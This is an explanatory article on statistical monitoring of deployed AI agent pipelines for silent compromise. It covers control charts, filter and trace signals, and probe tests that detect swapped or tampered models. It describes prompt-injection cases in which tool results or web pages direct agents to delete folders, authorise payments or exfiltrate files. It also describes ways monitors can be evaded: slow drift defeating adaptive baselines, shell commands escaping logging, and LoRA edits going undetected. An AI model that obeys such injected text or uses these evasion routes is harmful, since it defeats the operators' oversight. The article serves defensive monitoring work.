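# Statistical monitoring of deployed AI agents for silent compromise

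## Silent compromise and the idea of charting an agent's behaviour

Statistical monitoring of AI agents means computing numbers from an agent's everyday work, such as the share of requests its safety filter blocks, and checking whether those numbers have changed. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by searching files, sending email or running code. Operators already monitor such systems for cost and quality. They also need to monitor them for security, because someone may have altered the system in a way that does harm without producing an error. The techniques come from industrial quality control, where engineers plot measurements from a production line against limits and investigate when a point falls outside them.

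An *agent pipeline* is a deployed model together with its tools, memory, data sources and filters. A *filter* is a classifier or second model that screens the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block or flag them. A *session* is one complete run on one task, and a *trace* is the record of a session's steps (tool calls, arguments, results and messages).

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical run into eight stages. A user sends a prompt to a client program, which coordinates the rest. The client fetches a list of available tools and passes it to the model with the prompt. The model may consult a document store or its memory, and returns a plan of tool calls. The client executes the calls, collects the results, assembles a final prompt, obtains the final answer and delivers it. The middle stages can repeat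 many times within a session. An outsider can insert or change something at each hand-over.

### Where a pipeline can be compromised

A *silent compromise* is a harmful change that someone makes to a pipeline without causing an error or obvious failure. The model is one target. Zhang and colleagues list three ways to reach a live model: through its update channel, the registry that stores its files, or the environment in which it runs. An operator who rents the model from a provider usually cannot inspect the weights, so they could detect a swapped model only from its answers.

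Filters are also vulnerable to attack. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, includes classifiers among the components that give a deployed system its large attack surface. If someone loosens a filter's blocking threshold, nothing changes for ordinary users, but requests the filter used to block now go through, and every component still reports success.

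An attacker can exploit a tool by altering its code or just by controlling what it returns. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a working email search tool that returns a message saying the search failed and telling the agent to delete a project folder. Retrieved documents can be used in the same way, as when hidden text on a product-review page says that the user has authorised a payment. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a ranking from a software-security foundation, notes that poisoned memory changed behaviour long after the interaction that planted it, and cites an attack on Google's Gemini. The ranking includes a named incident for six of its ten categories.

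The last target is the agent's standing instructions, the system prompt that precedes every conversation. In May 2025 an xAI employee made an unauthorised change to the instructions of the company's chatbot Grok, and Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then kept bringing up South African racial politics in public replies. That compromise was easy to notice because the replies were public, whereas a comparable edit nudging an internal purchasing agent towards one supplier would have had no audience.

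Zhang and colleagues also list tampering with telemetry, the records a system produces about itself. This matters for monitoring because an attacker who can rewrite those records can change any statistic computed from them.

They argue more broadly that faults in conventional software usually have explicit symptoms and recognisable signatures, while attacks on LLM applications tend to cause context-dependent failures that standard checks miss. Theirs is a position paper with no measurements, but at least one well-documented case fits this description.

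### The postmark-mcp email server

In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the email delivery service Postmark published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The package was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and it let an agent send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, the developer had copied Postmark's code, and the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address, so that the developer received a copy. Postmark confirmed the sequence in a statement and disowned the package.

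The agent could not detect the extra recipient because the server added it after the call had left the agent. The agent called the same tool with the same arguments and got back the same confirmation, so a monitor built only on its traces would have shown no change. The outgoing mail logs showed an abrupt change, with one more recipient on every message from a certain version of the server onwards. Postmark told affected users to check those logs.

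According to registry dates, the tool was legitimate for about two days before it turned, not "for months" as Koi describes. The Hacker News (2025) gives 15 September for the upload and 17 September for version 1.0.16, with 1,643 downloads in all. Two days is too short for most users to have collected any useful history of normal behaviour. OSV's public malicious-package record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each exposed 10 to 50 emails a day. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies already installed.

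Koi says its scanner flagged the package because the package's behaviour changed between versions. The package had started sending blind copies of emails. Many harmless email tools offer this feature, so it was suspicious here only because it was new.

### Judging a session and judging a stream

Most security tools for agents examine one session at a time. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers several, including AlignmentCheck, which gives an LLM the user's original request and everything the agent has done. The LLM then decides whether the newest action serves a goal that did not come from the user. Another design needs less compute because it ignores content and only counts calls to each tool that appeared in its training data, so a session that uses only unfamiliar tools comes out as a row of zeros.

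*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes that operators of deployed systems ask whether the system's behavior has changed, rather than whether a particular answer is good. The evidence is then a sequence of sessions, none of which needs to look wrong on its own.

An invented pipeline, used for all later arithmetic, illustrates the difference. It runs 20,000 sessions a day, and its filter normally blocks 1% of them, or 200. A session is hijacked when an attacker's instructions have displaced the user's. A separate session detector reads the traces and flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 5% of ordinary ones.

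Suppose someone loosens the filter so that it blocks only 0.6% of sessions. Each day, 80 sessions that it would previously have blocked now run to completion. If these are users' own harmful requests, nobody has hijacked the agent, and the session detector flags about four of them, the same 5% it flags of all other sessions. But the daily count of blocks has dropped from 200 to 120, and anyone who plots that count can see the drop without reading any traces.

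Now suppose instead that an attacker hijacks one session on one day. The count of blocks barely changes, if at all. The session detector has an 80% chance of flagging the hijacked session, but it will also raise roughly 1,000 false flags. A pipeline needs both kinds of check because each can barely detect what the other catches.

### An alarm as a stopping time

Xie states the stream question in a form that covers nearly every method in use. Interaction number $t$ leaves a record, $X_t$, with three parts: what the model was given, what it answered, and whatever feedback came back from the user, a tool or the environment. A scoring rule turns each record, along with the history before it, into a number $Z_t$. This is the *monitored statistic*. It might be a calibration error, a rate of human corrections or a measure of whether answers agree with the retrieved documents; Xie is explicit that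 no universal score exists. The alarm time is

$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}.$$

After each new value, the monitor recomputes a summary $W_t$ of all the values so far, and it raises the alarm the first time $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$.

For the invented pipeline, let $Z_t$ be the number of blocked sessions on day $t$, let $W_t$ be the distance between that number and 200, and set $b$ at 50. The rule then alarms on the first day with fewer than 150 blocks or more than 250. A fall to 120 would almost certainly trigger an alarm at once, but a fall to 190 might go unnoticed for years because this $W_t$ uses only the latest day's count. CUSUM, the cumulative-sum rule, uses a $W_t$ that adds up small deviations over many days. Detection methods differ mostly in their choice of $W_t$.

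In the simplest model, the values follow one distribution, $F_0$, up to an unknown time $\kappa$, the *change point*, and another, $F_1$, afterwards. Xie warns that this model is often too simple for LLM systems, because successive interactions depend on one another. Users adapt to earlier answers, and tools feed results back into later prompts. In that case, the distribution of the next value *given the past* may be what changes. If bad days tend to cluster for reasons unrelated to compromise, a threshold computed as if sessions were independent can produce many more false alarms than planned.

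Xie's article is a discussion piece that offers a common way to frame the problem. It includes no experiments, so it does not establish whether any particular rule works on real agents.

### Baseline, false alarms and delay

In practice nobody knows $F_0$, so the operator estimates it from a period believed to be clean. This estimate is called the *baseline*. For the invented pipeline, it is 200 blocks a day with the usual scatter around 200. A baseline can be fixed or move with recent data. Getting one is harder than it sounds. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds for deviation among the gaps in current monitoring practice. One participant was also unclear what the plan would be once an anomaly turned up.

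A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has changed. The usual measure of how often a rule raises them is the *average run length*, the expected number of observations until an alarm. When nothing is wrong, a rule that runs once a day and has an independent 1% chance of alarming each day has an average run length of 100 days. The chance of at least one false alarm within the first 100 days is still $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

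Average run length is counted in observations, so the time between false alarms also depends on how often the rule takes one. With an average run length of 1,000, a rule that checks a daily count gives a false alarm every three years or so on average, while a rule that updates after every session, at 20,000 sessions a day, gives one every 72 minutes.

*Detection delay* is the time from the change point to the alarm, and it determines how long the harm continues. A three-day delay on the invented pipeline means 60,000 sessions run in a compromised state. With a fixed statistic and rule, raising $b$ lengthens both the average run length and the delay, so an operator cannot improve one without worsening the other.

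### Why drift and compromise look alike

None of these quantities refers to a cause. *Drift* is a change over time in the distribution of a pipeline's inputs or behaviour, whatever the cause. Xie lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy as places where it can begin, and an attacker would choose much the same places.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went through such a period in the spring of 2026 with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool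 choices. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its text short. This hurt code quality, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop.

The idle-session bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm it. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. An intruder who edited the system prompt or corrupted the agent's memory could have produced very similar complaints and much the same chart of task quality.

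Organisations may also mistake the first sign of an intrusion for a quality problem. This could easily happen to a team that follows Rao and colleagues, who put drift detection under functionality monitoring (does the system still work as intended?) and keep security monitoring separate.

Letting the baseline move can stop harmless drift from setting off alarms. However, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* that a chart that adjusts to legitimate change will also adjust to an attacker who moves slowly enough.

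## Choosing what to measure

A chart can only show a change in the number it plots, so an operator has to choose the number before choosing a rule. Practitioners at workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that it is often unclear what to monitor, and they mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data is easiest to get. Agent platforms commonly log token counts and response times, but neither is likely to change much when an email tool starts copying messages to a stranger.

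### Signals from the filter

The *block rate* is the number of sessions the filter blocked divided by the number it screened. It is very easy to compute, but it depends on the traffic as well as the filter. It falls if the filter weakens or if users make fewer forbidden requests.

Many filters give each session a score, say between 0 and 1, and block sessions that score above a threshold. An operator who logs every score, including those of allowed sessions, can track their distribution, for example as the share in each of ten bands. If someone raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the scores don't change, but sessions scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 now get through. If someone instead replaces the filter's model, the scores are likely to shift, even if the block rate stays the same.

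To measure disagreement, the operator sends a random sample of sessions to a second filter and counts how often the two filters' results differ. Both filters classify the same sessions, so a change in traffic affects this count less than it affects the block rate. Counting sessions that only the main filter would block separately from those that only the second would block helps, because when the main filter weakens, most of the added disagreements are of the second kind.

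Human reviewers can replace the second filter, but they need a well-chosen sample. In the invented pipeline with the loosened filter, about 80 of the 19,880 sessions allowed each day are sessions the filter used to block. A reviewer who reads 100 random allowed sessions a day would find one of these every two or three days. Reading the highest-scoring allowed sessions would find them much faster, provided the scores are still reliable.

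### Signals from the agent's traces

*BekchiAI* (2026), which describes a monitoring platform, lists typical events to log: model calls with their token counts and latency, tool calls and results, web addresses visited, the agent's plan, denied actions and the outcome. Many useful signals are counts of these events, such as steps per session, errors and retries per call, or calls to each tool per thousand sessions.

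Measuring the order of calls takes slightly more work. The operator can count pairs of consecutive calls, since reading a file and then sending an email may be a rare pair even where both calls are common. The platform in *BekchiAI* also compares the tools in the agent's plan with the tools the agent ran. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) borrows two measures from payment fraud detection: the number of turns between the first sensitive read and a later external send, and the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool. Features computed across turns nearly matched the paper's full detector by themselves. But the test sessions were simulated, using attack templates built around the patterns these features measure.

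A first-use signal compares each email recipient, file path or web host with a list from a clean period. Yu and colleagues liken it to the "new device" flag on a bank account. Agents contact new addresses for good reasons every day, so charting the daily rate of first uses makes more sense than investigating each one. A host whose name is within two character edits of a trusted one deserves more attention, and *BekchiAI* labels such hosts separately as probable impostors.

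*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that a classifier detected attacks better when its features captured the meaning of tool arguments and responses. It compared two sets of features on the same sessions. The first contained only the tool's name, a hash of its arguments and the length of its response. The second contained *embeddings* of the arguments and responses, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The same type of classifier scored an AUROC of 0.64 with the first set and 0.917 with the second. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing. Most of these attacks changed the tools' inputs and outputs but not the sequence of calls.

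The embedding-based detector still caught only 37% of attacks that altered just an argument, perhaps because file paths look alike. A first-use list would catch any new path. The 0.917 figure may also be somewhat too high, because every attacked session came from a single model while the ordinary ones came from eight, so a classifier could have learned that model's style.

For a stream, the operator can average the day's embeddings and chart the distance from the baseline average. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2025) applies this method to an agent's written reasoning, on the grounds that its outputs can stay stable while its reasons change. The evidence is a simulation of 17 agents, in which a common way of calibrating the drift limit flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk tier, purely because of sample size.

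*Token uncertainty* is the average surprisal of the tokens the model produced, where a token with probability $p$ has surprisal $-\log p$. The operator can compute it only if the model's provider returns those probabilities. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) removed this signal from a monitor and found no change in AUROC on four datasets, so operators without it probably lose little in detecting ordinary failures.

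*AgentShield* (2026) gives the agent decoys, which are fake tools and credentials that no legitimate task needs, so any use of one suggests a hijacked session. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal-use tests with one model. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 0.79%, which would mean 158 false alarms a day at 20,000 sessions a day.

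### Signals from outside the agent

Users notice problems that internal tests miss. During the Claude Code episode, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the faults in its own evaluations, and it credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples with identifying them. An operator can count thumbs-down ratings, undone actions or corrected answers. A participant told Rao and colleagues that such feedback arrives late and comes disproportionately from unhappy users. Attackers can also forge feedback, so Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for ratings that arrive in bursts, at fixed intervals or from one range of network addresses.

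*Reconciliation* compares what the agent reports with someone else's record of the result. An operator might check the payments the agent ordered against the bank statement, or the recipients it requested against those in the mail log. The second comparison would have exposed postmark-mcp. Dubey uses a narrower check that recomputes a run's stated total from the tool results it received. This check is useful because an invented figure in one of Dubey's test runs did not change the behavioural chart. However, it assumes the tool results are true, so it cannot expose a tool that returns false ones.

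Network and spending records show connections per host, bytes sent, cost per user and tool calls per request. They sometimes reveal faults nobody thought to look for. For example, the idle-session bug in Claude Code also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes explain separate complaints that usage limits were draining too fast. A chart of cost per session might have shown a clear jump while the complaints about quality still looked like noise.

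### Sensitivity, stability, cost and who can write the signal

A signal's *sensitivity* is the size of the change a compromise would cause, relative to the signal's normal variation. If sessions are independent, the invented pipeline's daily block count has a standard deviation of about 14, so the fall from 200 to 120 is nearly six standard deviations. A signal also has to be *stable* in normal use. Output length might be sensitive to a swapped model, but it also changes whenever a team edits a prompt or launches a feature. An operator who investigates every such change will soon start ignoring them.

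Measures differ greatly in the *resources* they require. Dubey's software took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to compute a step's signals, whereas a judge model adds a model call each time it checks a step. Human review requires even more, so most operators can use it only on a sample.

The last criterion, *who can write the signal*, matters most for security. If an attacker controls the agent, the agent's own account of what it did can't be trusted. Logs written by the agent's process are better, but the attacker may be able to alter or avoid them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command is enough to escape the logging built into agent frameworks, because the framework records that the command ran but not what it then did.

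The tool records from outside the agent's code. It reads decrypted model traffic and monitors the operating system's kernel for new processes, opened files and network connections. It links each action to a model response by checking which process started which, how soon the action followed the response, and whether a filename or address appears in both. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a password file to an outside server, and the tool recorded the whole sequence. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

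An attacker can break those links by leaving a file for an unrelated program to run later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each model interaction and carries it through files and network connections as well as processes, with an average overhead below 8%. Anyone with full control of the machine could still switch off either recorder. A bank's or mail provider's records are harder to reach because they are on another organisation's computers.

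Kernel and network records can also miss a compromise. The postmark-mcp server sent its extra copies of emails through Postmark's own service, so a log of contacted hosts would have shown only the usual host. Detection depends on a trustworthy party having recorded the particular thing that changed. In this case, that record was the mail log.

Attackers can also influence a signal through the text used to compute it. A judge model that reads tool results also reads any instructions an attacker has put there. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tests a version of AlignmentCheck that receives tool names and arguments but no results. This keeps the attacker's text in the results away from the judge, but it also hides direct evidence of the attack.

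### What each compromise should move

The entries below follow from how each attack works. An attacker who knows which signals an operator charts may be able to hold some of them steady.

| Compromise | Should move | Should stay roughly flat | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | Output length, embeddings, mix of tool calls, answers to fixed probes | Input-filter scores | A different model writes and plans differently, but users send the same requests |
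| Loosened filter threshold | Block rate, high-scoring sessions allowed, disagreement with a second filter | Distribution of filter scores | The filter scores as before and blocks less |
| Filter blind to one category | Blocks and disagreement in that category | Overall block rate | The category is a small share of all blocks |
| Tool that secretly copies data | Reconciled records, sometimes network traffic | Agent's traces, filter signals | The copying happens after the call leaves the agent |
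| Instructions hidden in a document or tool result | First uses, unplanned tools, sensitive reads followed by sends | Averages over all sessions | Only sessions that read the text can change |
| Poisoned memory | Arguments and destinations for the affected users | Error rate, averages over all users | The agent works normally from a false premise |
| Edited system prompt | Embeddings, share of each choice (such as supplier) | Errors, often tool-call counts | The edit can redirect decisions without changing the steps |
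| Altered telemetry | Gap between events sent and received, mismatch with outside records | The falsified charts | The attacker supplies normal-looking values |

Detecting poisoned memory requires a log that a pipeline may not keep. Zhang and colleagues propose tagging every response with the identifiers of the memory entries it drew on. An operator could then look for entries that repeatedly appear in sessions with low safety scores.

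### A filter that stops catching one kind of attack

Suppose that 10 of the example pipeline's 200 daily blocks are attempts to extract customer records, and that after an update the filter misses all of them. The total falls to 190, which is within normal daily variation because the standard deviation is 14. The operator would have to average about 18 days of totals before the drop reached three standard errors. If the update also made the filter block 10 more harmless requests a day, the total would stay at 200.

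A chart of that category alone falls from 10 to 0. If the blocks arrive independently, the chance of a day with none is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the operator has strong evidence on the first day. If the filter misses only half the category, the category chart takes about 4 days to reach three standard errors, while the total takes about 71.

The drop to zero could also mean that people stopped making such attempts. To rule this out, the operator needs a separate classifier that sorts *all* incoming sessions by category, so that the chart can show the share of each category that the filter blocks. If a dozen extraction attempts still arrive daily and the filter blocks none, the filter is at fault. The drawback is having to run a second classifier on 20,000 sessions a day.

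Splitting also leaves less data in each subtype. If the operator divides the category into ten subtypes, each averages one block a day and has none on 37% of normal days. Ten straight days without a block in one subtype would be only as strong as the evidence from one such day in the undivided category. More charts mean more false alarms unless the operator widens the limits.

Splitting the total into categories hides small, widespread changes the most. A 10% fall in blocking in every category lowers the total by 1.4 standard deviations, but with twenty equal categories each chart drops by only 0.3. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Missing information is too rare to stand out in any one kind, and only the pooled reports reveal that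 the model fails on long inputs. An operator should therefore keep the total and add charts for the few categories where a missed attack would do the most damage.

### Averages, maxima and tail counts

Categories help when the operator can guess where the harm will fall, but often it falls on a few sessions with nothing obvious in common. Suppose each session on the invented pipeline has a risk score, rescaled so that ordinary sessions follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An attacker hijacks 40 of the day's 20,000 sessions, and the hijacked sessions' scores average 3. The table compares three rules that each raise a false alarm on at most 1% of clean days.

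| Statistic | Alarm when | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | it exceeds 0.0164 | 7% |
| Maximum | any score exceeds 4.89 | 70% |
| Tail count | at least four scores exceed 4 | 93% |

The average does badly because the hijacked sessions add only 120 to a total whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 141$. The maximum avoids that noise but discards every score except the highest. On a clean day, fewer than one score exceeds 4 on average, and the attack adds about six more.

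Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out when a sum, a maximum and a tail count each succeed. With $n$ sessions, a sum stops being useful once the number of affected sessions falls well below $\sqrt{n}$. The maximum matches the best possible test only when that number is below about $n^{1/4}$. For 20,000 sessions, these boundaries are roughly 141 and 12. Between them, a tail count can detect attacks too weak for the maximum to detect. The results hold in the limit of large $n$, so the boundaries are only rough guides.

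A tail count needs a cut-off, and the best one depends on how strong the attack is, which nobody knows in advance. Donoho and Jin's *higher criticism* statistic tries many. It first converts each score to a p-value, the chance that an ordinary session would score at least as high, and then computes

$$\mathrm{HC}^* = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bigl[(\text{share of p-values} \le \alpha) - \alpha\bigr]}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

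For each level $\alpha$ up to a limit $\alpha_0$, the fraction measures how many standard deviations the tail count is above its expected value. The statistic is the largest of these values. Donoho and Jin proved that, as $n$ grows, the statistic detects any attack that a test given the attack's rarity and strength could detect, except exactly on the boundary between detectable and undetectable attacks.

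The proof assumes that sessions are independent and that the distribution of ordinary scores is known, but agent data will often violate both assumptions. One popular document can affect hundreds of sessions. The tail of the score distribution also takes a long time to estimate. At 0.63 scores above 4 per clean day, 100 clean days would give only about 63 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 13%.

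The same dilution happens inside a session, where one malicious step may be among thirty harmless ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* includes a detector that scores a session by its worst step. Dubey keeps separate running totals for text, token uncertainty and action data, and raises an alarm based on the largest. Averaging them would hide a shift in only one of them.

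Harm can also cluster by server or by user. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults that at first looked like normal variation. In its worst hour, the largest fault misrouted 16% of one model's requests. If those answers had scored 10 points lower on a quality measure, the hourly average would have dropped by 1.6 points. The symptoms and their rates differed between hardware platforms, so charting each platform separately would probably have made the faults easier to find.

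Charting each user separately can reveal a compromise too small to notice in the overall count. Suppose the invented pipeline serves 1,000 people with 20 sessions each per day, and 1% of sessions normally email a new address. Poisoned memory then makes one person's agent do so in five sessions in a day. The overall count rises from about 200 to 205, while that person's count rises from an expected 0.2 to 5. Across all 1,000 charts, chance alone would produce such a day less than once a year. This works only if the sessions are independent and the users are fairly alike. A salesperson's agent may email five new addresses on a normal day, so the operator would need to compare each user with their own history or with others in the same job.

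## Testing whether the model behind the pipeline has changed

Every signal computed from live sessions depends partly on what users asked for that day. Suppose someone swaps the invented pipeline's model for one whose answers are 3% shorter. With 20,000 sessions a day, chance moves the average length by only about 0.7%, if the standard deviation of length is about equal to its mean. But if Monday's tasks need answers 5% longer than Sunday's, the operator could easily miss the swap. More sessions per day would not help, because they would come from the same day's mix of tasks.

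A *probe* is a fixed test input that the operator sends to the model repeatedly. Because the input never changes, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or the system that serves it.

The answers still vary a little because the serving software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns, with a *temperature* setting that controls how random the draw is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. The operator therefore collects two samples of answers and tests whether they come from the same distribution, since comparing today's answer with yesterday's word for word would produce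 constant false alarms.

### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a service with answers from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. For two answers to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are reference answers and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service, the test estimates

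$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

If the model is unchanged, answers agree across the two samples about as often as within each, so the result is close to zero. To learn how large the result can get by chance, the operator can use a *permutation test*, shuffling the answers between the samples many times and recomputing the result each time.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had watermarked the model's output or *quantized* the model (stored its weights at lower precision to save money). It detected every swap to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

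*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reduces each answer to simple features such as word count and sentiment, then compares the distribution of each feature in two batches of answers. Word count worked best. With 11,000 answers per batch, it detected 97% of cases in which the share of answers from a second model differed between batches by three percentage points, but none in which it differed by two. The models were old, mostly from the GPT-3 generation.

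One of their experiments resembles a silent compromise. They added a line to a Llama model's system prompt calling it the saddest LLM ever, and an instruction to ignore that description. The 3,000 book reviews it then wrote looked ordinary individually, but their average sentiment score was 0.42, compared with 0.58 without the added line. Calling the model the happiest LLM ever also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test can therefore detect an altered prompt, but the direction of the shift may be misleading.

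*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 very short answers per check, which is cheaper than generating thousands of long ones. The model has to pick from a small set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The method sends five such prompts 50 times each and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts for each prompt with those from 1,000 stored answers from a trusted service. The results are then combined, with the most weight given to the prompts with the strongest evidence.

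For four current models, the audits were correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 each. However, the model had been swapped in 15 of the 16 cases behind each average, so accuracy this high is possible even with the test's nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a daily audit would raise a false alarm about once every 20 days.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for repeated checks. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, converts the answers to embeddings and measures their distance from a baseline set. It accumulates evidence across checks, so a small change can eventually trigger an alarm. In tests on a locally hosted model, it detected a new model family, a version upgrade, different serving software and quantization at the first check after each change. It needed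 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Other tools are built to identify which model is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one, LLMmap, that uses eight queries to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. LLMmap is designed to ignore small changes, so it could easily identify a tampered model as the original.

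### Log-probability tracking

An answer shows which token the software drew but not how likely it was. Some providers also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its top candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them. Chauvin and colleagues use these in a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.

The operator repeats this request several times in each of two periods and averages each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from a response, the operator fills in the lowest value that response contains. With $n$ tokens and averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, the test statistic is

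$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose there are two candidate tokens, "Hello" and "It". The average log-probability of "Hello" moves from −0.20 to −0.25, and that of "It" moves from −1.80 to −1.60, so $S$ is $(0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.125$. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from 82% to 78%. An operator who could only count how often each answer appeared would need about 1,800 answers in each period for that drop to reach three standard errors. With log-probabilities, ten readings may be enough if the server's fluctuations are small.

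To measure sensitivity, the researchers built *TinyChange*, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They made 58 variants of each of five open models, 290 in total, by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Log-probability tracking scored an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test from Gao and colleagues and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so their overall scores do not clearly show which is better.

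The difference is clearer for very small changes. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions needed about 6% to be removed and the test from Gao and colleagues needed half. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. An attacker might well choose LoRA because it needs less computing power, although implanting a new behaviour would probably take many steps.

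At GPT-4.1 prices, sending the "x" request once an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the prompts in the test from Gao and colleagues and $332 for the algebra questions. At one reading an hour, a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. The main obstacle is that many endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) don't return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

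### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity using only the text of the answers. Its method, B3IT, uses *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

Suppose only two tokens are in contention, and the model's raw score for token A exceeds its score for token B by a gap $g$. At temperature $T$, the software picks A with probability

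$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is 50% at any temperature. If a small edit to the weights opens a gap of 0.01, $p$ rises to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and an operator would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises to 99.995%, and ten answers would probably be enough, since a tie would produce ten identical answers only once in 512 tries.

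Low temperature helps only near a tie. If the gap starts at 1, the software picks A almost every time at a temperature of 0.001, and it still does so if an edit moves the gap by 0.01. The paper proves a general version of this. With two tokens, if an edit moves the gap by a small amount $\Delta$, the squared signal-to-noise ratio per answer is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{T^2}.$$

At a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 as the temperature falls, so the ratio $p(1-p)/T^2$ grows without limit. Away from a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

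Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and server fluctuations make some near-ties behave like exact ties. To find border inputs, the operator sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that receive more than one answer. The researchers found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on their budget. The operator then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and collects three new answers to each at every later check.

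Sampling only three answers per prompt can cause false alarms. At a perfect tie, all three match a quarter of the time, so all five prompts would appear to have changed in about one check in 1,000. With hourly checks, that is a false alarm about every six weeks. In their field study, the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, which filters out these false alarms but delays detection.

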